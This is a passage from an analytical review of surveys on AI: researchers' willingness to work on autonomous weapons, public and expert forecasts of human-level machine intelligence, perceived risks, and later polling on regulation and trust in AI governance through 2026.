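| Speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 25% | 13% | 4% |

The 31% who chose resignation were about 95 people. Among those who opposed autonomous weapons work, 42% chose resignation and fewer than 1% would do nothing.

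Resigning over autonomous weapons was as popular as joining a protest and somewhat more popular than speaking out in public, though it is normally a much greater sacrifice. One reason may be that the option also covered threatening to resign, which a person can do privately and take back. Another may be that machine learning researchers were in demand and could expect to find other work. Some may also have objected to taking part without wanting to campaign against their colleagues.

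Most of the researchers surveyed worked at universities, so the scenario must have been remote for many of them. A doctoral student would have had to imagine the university deciding to build autonomous weapons, and then giving up a degree over it. Respondents could easily say they would make such a sacrifice if they didn't expect to have to.

### Project Maven

The survey also covered a real decision, Google's choice not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer vision project. Respondents read a short description of the project and the decision. Of 453 people, 38% strongly supported the decision, 21% somewhat supported it, 23% were neutral and 9% opposed it. The rest didn't know or gave no answer.

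Support for Google's withdrawal (59%) fell between opposition to work on autonomous weapons (74%) and opposition to surveillance work (41%), which makes sense for a project that analysed images for military operations. Each additional point of opposition to autonomous weapons research was associated with about half a point more support for the withdrawal.

The description may have encouraged support, because it said that some employees had raised ethical concerns but gave no argument for the contract. If respondents saw the questions in the printed order, about 70% of them had also just been asked about lethal autonomous weapons, although Maven was not such a weapon. These respondents were selected at random, so comparing them with the others would show whether the earlier question had affected their view of Google. The article doesn't report this comparison.

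### AI professionals in American companies

In spring 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI skills who worked for companies in six American cities. Their report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), whose title quotes two of the answers, found much less hostility to military work. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

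Their survey included an experiment in which each respondent considered one of five imaginary contracts. 86% were willing to take part in a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42% for a project to build augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. Only about 20 people considered each of these contracts, so the percentages are very rough, but a gap of 44 points is too large to be chance. Willingness did not clearly depend on whether a project served the United States alone or its allies as well.

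Zhang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the CSET survey, since both groups objected most to uses in combat. The answers about resigning look less consistent. In the CSET survey, resigning, protesting and speaking out publicly were the actions that the fewest people considered, while almost a third of the conference authors said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons. Most of this difference is probably because the surveys asked about different projects. CSET's included a headset for soldiers and a weather forecast, neither of which is much like a weapon that picks its own targets. Only 2% of the conference authors would have resigned over logistics work.

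The surveys also sampled different people. The CSET respondents worked in industry, 62% of them for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and 81% of those who stated their citizenship were American. Working in industry doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference in results, because industry and academic researchers agreed closely about autonomous weapons in the 2019 survey. Nationality could matter more.

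The CSET survey is also much weaker evidence about the group it studied. Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 answers, a response rate of 4%. With so few answers, even a lopsided result is a poor guide to the views of everyone invited. If a quarter of respondents felt negative, half of all those invited would still feel negative as long as just over half of the non-respondents did. Removing references to defence and national security from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate. This is some reassurance that the topic did not drive people away, but the trial was small, and Aiken and colleagues treat their results as a first step.

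CSET's later *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* left out much of this caution. It said that CSET's survey and another one both found that most tech professionals were "comfortable and willing to work on DOD projects". In the 2020 survey, that holds only if neutral respondents count as comfortable, or if responses to all five hypothetical contracts are combined, in which case 64% were willing. The combined figure depends on the choice of contracts. Two of the five were for disaster relief, and a list with more battlefield projects would have produced a lower figure.

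### Intentions and conduct

Project Maven allows a rough comparison between what researchers said they would do and what technology workers did. In the 2019 survey, 45% said they would sign a petition against their organisation's work on autonomous weapons and 31% said they would resign or threaten to, a ratio of about three to two. At Google in 2018, thousands signed the letter against Maven, while Aiken and colleagues report that "several" employees resigned, so signers outnumbered resigners by hundreds to one.

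The comparison exaggerates the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and most of the people who signed the letter were probably not machine learning researchers. Some employees may have threatened to resign without telling the press. Google also let the contract lapse, which removed the reason for others to leave. Still, the gap is so large that it would be unwise to treat the 31% as a forecast of resignations.

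In 2018, Microsoft employees also called on their company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Department of Defense cloud computing contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the company should support the people who defend the country and could help shape how they use new technology. Microsoft kept its bid in and won the contract in October 2019, just after most of the researchers had completed their questionnaires.

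After Maven, Google also said it would not support the use of AI in weapons. It dropped that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. This change tests stated intentions better than a single contract does, because it affects people who may have joined the company because of the old pledge. But a staff letter or a well-publicised resignation would not be enough to show whether employees generally act on their stated intentions. Journalists hear about employees who protest, but seldom about those who object and stay. They also rarely know how many employees objected, so they cannot calculate what share of them acted.

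Outsiders can rarely see researchers avoiding the project, the most popular action in the 2019 survey. A researcher can ask for a different assignment without saying why. Others may have acted on their views years earlier by choosing a university or a company without military contracts, and so will never need to resign. In the CSET survey, some respondents said that concerns about the Department of Defense had affected where they chose to work. A count of resignations would miss these people and make researchers' objections look weaker than they are.

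An employee also has to know about a weapons contract before resigning over it. Only 17% of the CSET respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and 31% knew more than half of the time. The best test would be to return to the researchers who answered in 2019, identify those whose employers have since taken on such work, and ask what they knew and did.

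## When both groups expected human-level machine intelligence

Near the end of the 2018 questionnaire, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely it was that machines would outperform people at almost all work within 10, 20 and 50 years. They called this "high-level machine intelligence", a term from the 2016 survey of researchers. The team that surveyed researchers in 2019 asked most of them about "human-level" machine intelligence instead.

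| Group | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| US public, 2018 | Machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today | 2026 |
| Researchers, 2019 | Machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them | 2060 |
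| Recontacted researchers, 2019 | Same as 2016 | 2076 |

The 2016 definition is the strictest, because machines wouldn't meet it if people still did even one task better or more cheaply. The public's definition is the loosest if taken literally. The median human can't set a broken leg or translate Japanese, so a machine that did either badly would still meet the standard for that task. The 2019 definition avoids this problem by comparing machines with people who do the task for a living.

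Most members of the public probably didn't read the sentence so closely. They were also told that the tasks included asking the kind of common-sense questions a travel agent asks, and that they should ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

### Where the 54% comes from

Zhang and Dafoe report that the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The published answers fall into seven ranges, so no respondent could have answered 54%.

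| Chance that the machines will exist | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 5–20% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| 20–40% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 60–80% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| 80–95% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| More than 95% | 7% | 18% | 41% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13% | 14% | 16% |

Zhang and Dafoe converted each range to its midpoint, so an answer of 40–60% counted as 50%. As elsewhere in the survey, they counted "don't know" as the average answer, which was 54% for the ten-year question.

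The median is the middle value when all 2,000 respondents are ranked from the lowest forecast to the highest. Those at 50% or below make up 47.8% of the sample. The next 13.0% gave no forecast and received the value 54%. The halfway point falls among them, so the median respondent gave no forecast.

Among respondents who gave a probability, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. About 45% put the chance above 60%, and 32% put it below 40%. The average was 54%, but the median makes it safer to say that the typical American thought human-level machine intelligence about as likely as not within ten years.

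The other two medians are still correct. The 70% for 2038 also falls among the people who gave no forecast, but the median of the actual forecasts is the 60–80% range, whose midpoint is also 70%. The 88% for 2068 is the rounded midpoint of the 80–95% range.

On average, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a 48% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 69% chance by 2068, compared with 55% and 81% among everyone else.

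### A gap of 35 years

To compare the public with the researchers of 2016, Zhang and Dafoe used the same method of combining forecasts as the earlier survey. For each person they fitted a smooth curve to the three answers, giving a probability Fᵢ(t) that the machines would exist by year t. They then averaged the curves of all N people:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

F(t) reaches 0.5, an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, in 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers. The public's date was unusually early. In their paper on the 2019 forecasts, Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the subject since 1972, and none of the combined forecasts fell before 2030.

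Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the looser definition explains the gap. They consider 35 years too large a difference, and they say the public gave similar answers under the 2016 definition in their 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk. The pilot's median forecasts were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. However, the pilot definition they quote describes computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower bar than the 2016 definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot therefore can't show how Americans would have answered the researchers' question.

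The 2019 survey is better evidence for their view. Its definition was much closer to the public's, yet researchers still gave 2060. The remaining difference in definition, between the median human and the median human paid to do the task, would have to account for more than 30 years to explain the gap.

The form of the question could also affect the answers. The public gave probabilities for fixed years. Some of the researchers did the same, while others were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the number of years. In 2019, as in 2016, researchers given fixed probabilities expected human-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2019 their expected wait was about 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues report the difference as 57%, but their estimate is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means the wait was e^−0.57, or about 57%, as long. Everyone in the public sample was given fixed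 years, the version that led researchers to give later dates, so using the same version for both groups would probably have widened the gap between them.

The public's answer scale may have had the opposite effect. Respondents who had no idea and picked the middle range were recorded as expecting an even chance within ten years. Researchers entered their own numbers, so they had no middle range to choose. This difference can't account for all of the public's optimism, since 39% of the whole sample chose a range above the middle one, but it could have made the combined date earlier. Asking half of the public respondents to name a year would have tested this.

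Other non-experts also expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than experts did, though the gap was smaller. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median expert predicted an even chance of it by 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI predicted the same by 2039.

### The researchers' forecasts in 2019

Of the 524 responses, 214 had no answers to the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues also removed two people who typed nonsense and 12 whose probabilities fell for later years, since the chance that an event has happened by a given year can't fall as the years go on. That left 296 people, 289 of whom forecast human-level machine intelligence.

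The team combined the forecasts using a different method from the 2016 survey's. They described each person's curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and took the median of each across the group, which gives extreme forecasts less influence. Applied to the 2016 answers, this method gives 2058 rather than 2061. The fair comparison is therefore between 2058 and 2060, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both methods assume that human-level machine intelligence is certain to exist eventually, although some respondents may have thought it never would.

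The forecasts of the 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys moved further, from a combined date of 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. The definition and the form of question were the same both times, so neither can explain the change. With so few people, however, the change could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

Each researcher also forecast when three specific milestones from a list would be reached. Eighteen of the listed milestones had also been in the 2016 survey, and researchers in 2019 expected 13 of them sooner. The year by which researchers saw an even chance of an AI-written novel making the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for a strong performance in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, became 29 years earlier. The new wording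 should have made the forecast dates later, because the 2016 question was about when a leading laboratory could reach the milestone within a year if it tried, while the 2019 question was about when somebody would have publicly done so. Whether the overall shift is statistically significant depends on the test.

Oddly, the forecast dates for specific achievements moved earlier while the date for human-level machine intelligence stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of forecasts, so people who expected a bestselling AI novelist early did not tend to expect human-level machines early. This suggests that many researchers did not base their date for human-level machine intelligence on when they expected the nearer steps.

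By January 2022 there was a little evidence of how accurate the forecasts of specific milestones were. The 2016 group had given an even chance of AI beating people across a set of Atari games by late 2033, and the 2019 group by 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after most of the 2019 answers, DeepMind published a system that did it. Another program beat top poker players in July 2019, two years before the 2016 group's date. But looking only at milestones that have already happened favors those that came earlier than researchers expected. Across the whole list, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would have happened by January 2022, and two had. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one had. Both differences could be due to chance.

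### Whether people wanted such machines

Americans were less supportive of developing high-level machine intelligence than of developing AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe found that 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% did neither and 12% didn't know. Supporters outnumbered opponents by four percentage points, compared with 19 for AI in general. Most people gave similar answers to both questions (the correlation was 0.61).

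The same groups were the most favourable. Support was 45% among people with computing experience and 23% among those without. It was 47% in households with incomes above $100,000 a year and 24% in those below $30,000, and 39% among men and 25% among women. Zhang and Dafoe mention the gender gap because some writers had claimed that the people who worry about advanced AI are mainly men.

A four-year degree made no difference after controls, although it had predicted support for AI in general. The report calls a degree a significant predictor of opposition among people equally supportive of AI, but its regression table does not mark that estimate as significant.

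When asked to suppose that such machines could exist one day, 5% of respondents expected their long-run effect on humanity to be extremely good, 21% good on balance, 21% more or less neutral, 22% bad on balance, and 12% "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The remaining 18% didn't know. Together, 34% expected harm and about 27% expected a benefit. Since 27% opposed development, at least 7% of respondents expected harm but didn't oppose development.

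### Why 12% of people is not a 12% risk

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, and 12% of the Americans surveyed chose that outcome. Each American picked one outcome, while each researcher divided 100% among all five, so the similar figures don't show that the two groups were about equally worried.

Suppose every researcher gave extinction or something similar a 9% chance and thought a good outcome more likely. The average probability would be 9%, but none of them would have chosen "extremely bad" if asked the public's question.

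Estimating the public's average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from its answers is no easier. Of the people who gave an opinion, 14% chose "extremely bad". There were five options, so if everyone picked the outcome they thought most likely, those 14% must each have given it a probability of at least 20%. The others could have given it anything from zero to almost 50%. The average could therefore have been anywhere from 3% to 57%.

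Zhang and Dafoe tried to put the groups on one scale, from −2 for extremely bad to 2 for extremely good. For each researcher, they multiplied the value of every outcome by its probability and added up the results. They report an average of 0.08 for the researchers and −0.17 for the public. The researchers' score looks wrong. Their average probabilities were 27% for an extremely good outcome and 9% for an extremely bad one, and these two alone contribute:

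2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36

For the total to be as low as 0.08, the researchers would have had to give "on balance bad" 28 percentage points more than "on balance good". The later paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 0.52 for the same 2016 survey and 0.59 for 2019. With 0.52, the gap between researchers and the public is about 0.7 points, nearly three times the gap with 0.08.

In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2%, but the mean can be several times higher than the median when a minority give very high answers. The medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75% because each comes from a different person, so together they don't describe any one researcher's view.

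### The implied risk of 80%

To infer how dangerous the public thought high-level machine intelligence was, Zhang and Dafoe combined its forecast of when such machines would exist with its estimate of a 45% chance of widespread harm from AI within ten years. They reasoned that if respondents believed only high-level machine intelligence could cause such harm, the implied risk was 80%, given that it existed within ten years.

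They don't show the calculation, but the published answers give almost the same number. The chance of harm if the machines exist is:

P(harm | machines) = P(harm and machines) / P(machines)

If harm can come only from these machines, the probability of harm given that they are developed is the probability of harm divided by the probability that they are developed. Respondents gave average probabilities of 44% for harm and 54% for the machines, which gives 0.44 / 0.54 ≈ 0.81.

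The assumption conflicts with other answers in the survey. Respondents thought AI-assisted surveillance and cyber attacks were more likely than not to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and neither requires a machine that can do almost all human work. The description of the risk also included harm to the economy, so people could have been thinking of job losses.

Without the assumption, 81% is only the highest value consistent with the averages. If respondents thought harm equally likely with or without the machines, the figure would be 44%. It could even be zero if they expected harm only without the machines, because the 46% chance that the machines don't exist is greater than the 44% chance of harm.

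The calculation also gives an implied risk of 100% for anyone who chose the middle range for both questions, so people who chose it because they had no idea can appear extremely fearful. The data would allow a better check, since the same people answered both questions. Anyone who rated harm from AI as more likely than human-level machine intelligence can't have believed that only such machines could cause the harm. Zhang and Dafoe presented the 80% as a tentative inference and asked for more research, and it shouldn't be quoted as something the public believed.

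### The forecasts in December 2026

AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, reran the original researcher survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It treats the 2019 survey separately. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had changed many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

The latest results appeared in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, lists the dates for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence.

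| Survey | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The biggest change came between the 2022 survey, which ended in August, and the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, a likely cause, though the surveys can't prove it. The group invited also changed. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2024 survey covered six conferences and journals. It received 1,580 usable answers, with a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less.

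In eight years, researchers moved their forecast 19 years earlier, more than half of the original gap between it and the public's forecast of 2026. This makes the researchers' original forecast of 2061 look like a poor basis for planning, though it doesn't show that the public knew better.

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. This gap is another reason for caution, and it is larger than the 35-year gap between the public and the researchers. Portfolio reports that the survey team has no clear explanation for it.

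The median researcher in 2024 also gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% from 2019, because the 2024 question included loss of power and asked about future AI in general rather than the effects of human-level machines.

The public may now be more cautious than the experts about near-term developments. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI specialists, found that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of its forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. These questions cover the use of AI over a few years, so people could give low answers and still expect human-level machines early. The panel's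 median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

Some forecasters give far earlier dates for narrower events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). According to the title of the November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress by AI itself, will probably happen in 2027. These are the judgements of a few people, and an AI that replaces programmers would still be a long way from doing every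 human task.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews also asked each researcher to choose a single long-term outcome, as the American public had done in 2018, and 10% chose an extremely negative one. That figure is a share of people, like the public's 12%, but it represents only ten researchers, and they were judging AI as a whole.

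A machine could meet the Cybernews definition without being able to nurse a patient or repair a roof. The definition in the 2018 survey of the American public covered almost all economically relevant tasks, including physical work. The 23 researchers who said general intelligence had arrived therefore weren't necessarily saying that the public's forecast had come true. The public gave a chance of about 50% within ten years, a period that ends in 2028. The outcome alone won't show whether that was a good estimate, because either result is compatible with it.

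## What later surveys found, 2020 to 2026

Pollsters have asked about AI far more often since ChatGPT's release than they did in 2018, but they have seldom repeated an earlier question word for word. Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same kind of people the same question in the same way, which GovAI did once for part of its American survey. Most other comparisons with its results are less exact, and some of the largest apparent changes probably come from differences in wording.

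### GovAI's second public survey

In early 2023, GovAI and colleagues at several American institutions again asked Americans the careful-management question, and also asked people in ten European countries. YouGov surveyed 4,000 American adults online from 17 January to 8 February. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 10,500 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 17 January to 28 February. GovAI dropped the European respondents who failed both attention checks, leaving 9,350. In April 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 91% of Americans and 92% of Europeans agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management".

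They put the rise among Americans at eight percentage points, from 83% in 2018. The 2023 question was about AI alone, though, while the 83% pools the three wordings of 2018. The people who judged AI alone in 2018 were at 84%, so the like-for-like rise is seven points. About 667 people saw that version, which gives a standard error for the difference of:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 667 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 4000) ≈ 0.015

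The 95% range for the rise therefore runs from about 4 to 10 points, or slightly wider with weighting. Both times, YouGov collected the answers online, matched its panel members on the same four traits, and used the same answer options. However, respondents in 2018 had also seen five current uses of AI, most of them benign, whereas the definition published for 2023 contains no examples. This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, so the American figures show a trend.

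Much of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. "Don't know" answers fell by six points, while disagreement was already so low in 2018 that it could hardly fall further. The rise in the share who "totally agree", from 52% to 71%, is more striking. Even if everyone who stopped answering "don't know" moved straight to "totally agree", 13 of those 19 points would have to come from people who already had a view.

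The European comparison is weaker. The 2017 Eurobarometer found 88% agreement, but it used face-to-face interviews, asked about robots as well as AI, and covered every EU member state. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the 2017 answers by country in an appendix to its first report, so the effect of the different countries can be estimated. Weighted by population, the ten countries surveyed in 2023 had about 89% agreement in 2017, with 54% totally agreeing. Agreement in those countries therefore rose by about three points, which the change from an interviewer to a web page could plausibly have produced. The share who totally agreed rose 14 points, to 68%, which is harder to attribute to method.

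Dreksler and colleagues concede that the statement "invites consent from respondents". They argue that a constant tendency to agree cannot explain a rise when the wording stayed the same. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't account for changes in the technology. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarises a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, in which 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review, had noted that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. A program that holds conversations fits that picture much better than a spam filter. Some of the people who "totally agree" in 2023 may have held the same attitude to technology as before but had a more powerful machine in mind.

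The American sample included 775 people who had also answered in 2018. Comparing each person's two answers would remove any difference caused by new people joining the panel. The test would be imperfect because these 775 are only 39% of the original respondents, and people who stay on a survey panel for five years may be unusual. Dreksler and colleagues promised this analysis in a full report, along with results on which problems worried people most. Unfortunately, that report does not appear to have been published. Repeat results would be most useful for the 13 problems and the trust questions.

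By 2023, Dafoe had joined the AI company DeepMind, partway through the project, and Horowitz had taken leave to work at the US Department of Defense. According to the post, neither could veto the survey's contents or see the data before publication.

### Managing AI and regulating it

The 2018 survey left open whether people who want careful management also want laws. In spring 2021, a team led by Matthew O'Shaughnessy of the Georgia Institute of Technology asked about the two separately. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) states that the team adapted its definition of AI and the phrases "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government" from Zhang and Dafoe. This is the clearest case of another research team borrowing from the GovAI survey. The team also fixed one of that survey's weaknesses by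 offering a five-point scale.

They surveyed 3,524 American adults through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. Both groups strongly supported careful management of AI, but their support for government regulation was much weaker. For most specific uses of AI, less than half of the public supported regulation, though supporters still far outnumbered opponents. Autonomous weapons were the exception, with a majority of the public in favour of regulating them.

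O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the students experts. Most had technical jobs, but only 12% worked directly in AI. They were far more enthusiastic than the public about using AI, by 1.17 points on the five-point scale, but supported regulation about as much (a difference of 0.02 points). They also favoured careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points.

Support for regulating AI seems to have been growing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GovAI's 2025 overview, *What does the public think about AI*, cites an international survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues in which the share of Americans who thought AI needed regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in October 2022.

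Later figures depend heavily on the proposal and the answers offered. In January 2023, Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, and 41% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, found 70% in favour of a similar agency. The 70% includes people who only leaned towards yes, so the difference doesn't show that support rose by 15 points in three months. Rethink Priorities says it designed its questions to broadly replicate those of previous surveys, and it evidently based this one on Monmouth's poll rather than GovAI's.

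The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), founded in 2023 to study public opinion and to campaign for "responsible" AI policies, commissioned YouGov to run several polls of voters. One question in July 2023 began with the statement that some policymakers want government regulation "because industry will move too quickly", while others say that industry has more expertise and should regulate itself. Respondents preferred government regulation by 57% to 18%. Presenting both sides is fairer than presenting one, but the answers then depend partly on how good each argument is. GovAI's overview advises readers to look at the wording of these polls before drawing conclusions.

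By 2025 the subject had also become more divisive, and perhaps more partisan. The third wave of the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), conducted that August, found sharp divides over government intervention, which the careful-management question is too vague to detect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that earlier research establishes support for managing risks but gives little insight into which policy features people want. Its survey, fielded in seven countries in December 2025, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages of policies with randomly varied features. This requires them to make trade-offs, which the careful-management question did not.

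### Support and concern

None of these surveys repeats GovAI's question on whether people support developing AI, so there is no later figure to compare with the 41% who said they did in 2018. Most pollsters have instead asked how people feel about AI or what effects they expect it to have.

The best evidence of a change in opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked Americans whether the increased use of AI made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52%, and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. The remaining share, mostly people who felt both equally, fell from 47% to 38%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in concern. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes it more reliable for measuring trends than a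 volunteer panel. GovAI's second survey took place near the start of this period, so it probably missed most of the rise.

Few surveys of public opinion on AI use random samples. For the 2025 overview, GovAI worked with researchers who had built a database of 1,872 survey questions about AI from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Of the 112 public opinion studies whose sampling they could classify, 18% used random samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments (as GovAI had), and 43% used online samples with neither. The overview found no long-running tracker of general attitudes to AI in the United States, though Germany had a monthly one from 2020 to 2024.

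Other repeated surveys of Americans showed the same trend as Pew's. The polling company Ipsos found that 63% of Americans agreed in 2023 that products using AI made them nervous, 11 points more than in December 2021. YouGov, which asks the same question about automation twice a year, found that 33% were fairly or very worried in 2024 that machines would take over their own type of work, up from 23% in 2021. Most (62%) were still not worried.

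In the World Risk Poll, far more North Americans had no opinion in 2021 than in 2019 on whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country. The share who expected mostly harm fell from 47% to 34%, and the share who expected mostly help fell from 41% to 33%. The balance between the two sides barely changed, so the fall in expected harm is not a clear sign of growing optimism.

Since 2023 the evidence is patchier. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports that a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 found significant concern about what AI will do to human abilities and a strong desire for more personal control over AI. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling company Civiqs, tracked opinion from April to August 2025. It reports that most people did not trust AI to be safe or helpful, and that a growing number thought it was having a negative impact on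 the world. The report also advertises Civiqs as a specialist in tracking attitudes to AI.

By contrast, another 2025 poll, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?*, found that more Americans expected AI to make things better than worse. It was published as a slide deck and has the same title as GovAI's overview. Both findings may well be right, because a person can expect AI to improve medicine and the economy and still feel more concerned than excited about it. Pollsters also differ in how easy they make it to give no opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in an interview that Pew often offers the answer "not sure", and that about a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

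The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), the newest American poll, was published in July and also found that adults had mixed views about AI's implications. In 2018 more than a third of Americans had taken no side on whether to develop AI. Americans still seem ambivalent, although they now lean towards concern.

People who are concerned also tend to want AI to advance more slowly. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow down its development and use. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* similarly described the American public as seriously concerned about the pace of development. Someone can support a technology and still want it to arrive later, so these results do not mean that opposition to AI had tripled from 22% in 2018.

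### Trust in companies and governments

In 2018, 42% of Americans had confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's best interests, and 27% had confidence in the federal government. Later pollsters asked about trust in many different ways.

Morning Consult asked 2,105 adults in September 2021 whether they trusted various bodies to "develop and oversee the standards" for regulating AI. The question, reproduced in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), calls for a single answer about both making and enforcing standards, and it covers both laws and professional ethics. Its results therefore cannot extend either of GovAI's two series.

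Gillespie and colleagues came closer in 2022, when they asked people in several countries how confident they were in institutions to regulate and govern AI in the best interests of the public. The phrase and the list of institutions closely resemble GovAI's, though that does not prove they were borrowed. Across all the countries, 47% had high or complete confidence in national universities, 47% in security and defence forces and 45% in international research organisations. University researchers and the military had also come first among Americans in 2018, when GovAI asked about developing AI. This suggests that GovAI would have found something similar had it asked whom Americans trusted to manage AI and included both groups on the list.

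Gillespie and colleagues found that Americans had slightly less confidence in the government than in technology companies, with 49% lacking confidence in the government. The companies' lead looks smaller than the 15 points recorded in 2018, but the surveys used different answer scales, and one comparison is not enough to conclude that companies lost ground.

Two polls from 2023 show how much wording matters. In July, 82% of voters in AIPI's poll agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. In October, 48% of American adults said they trusted technology companies to ensure that their AI is safe and will not harm society, and 44% did not. The October figures come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government commissioned from Deltapoll in nine countries before its AI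 Safety Summit. Trust in the companies is unlikely to have recovered that much in three months. AIPI asked people to agree with a negative statement, and it asked about self-regulation, which many people reject even for industries they like. In the British survey, 73% of Americans wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, so many of those who trusted the companies also wanted outside testing.

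*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 on the research institute RAND's own panel. Asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the highest score, ten, and 78% gave six or more. The question gave the government or a non-profit as examples and covered only systems that rival or exceed human abilities, so it does not continue the careful-management series. It does confirm that support for some kind of oversight remains strong when the wording changes.

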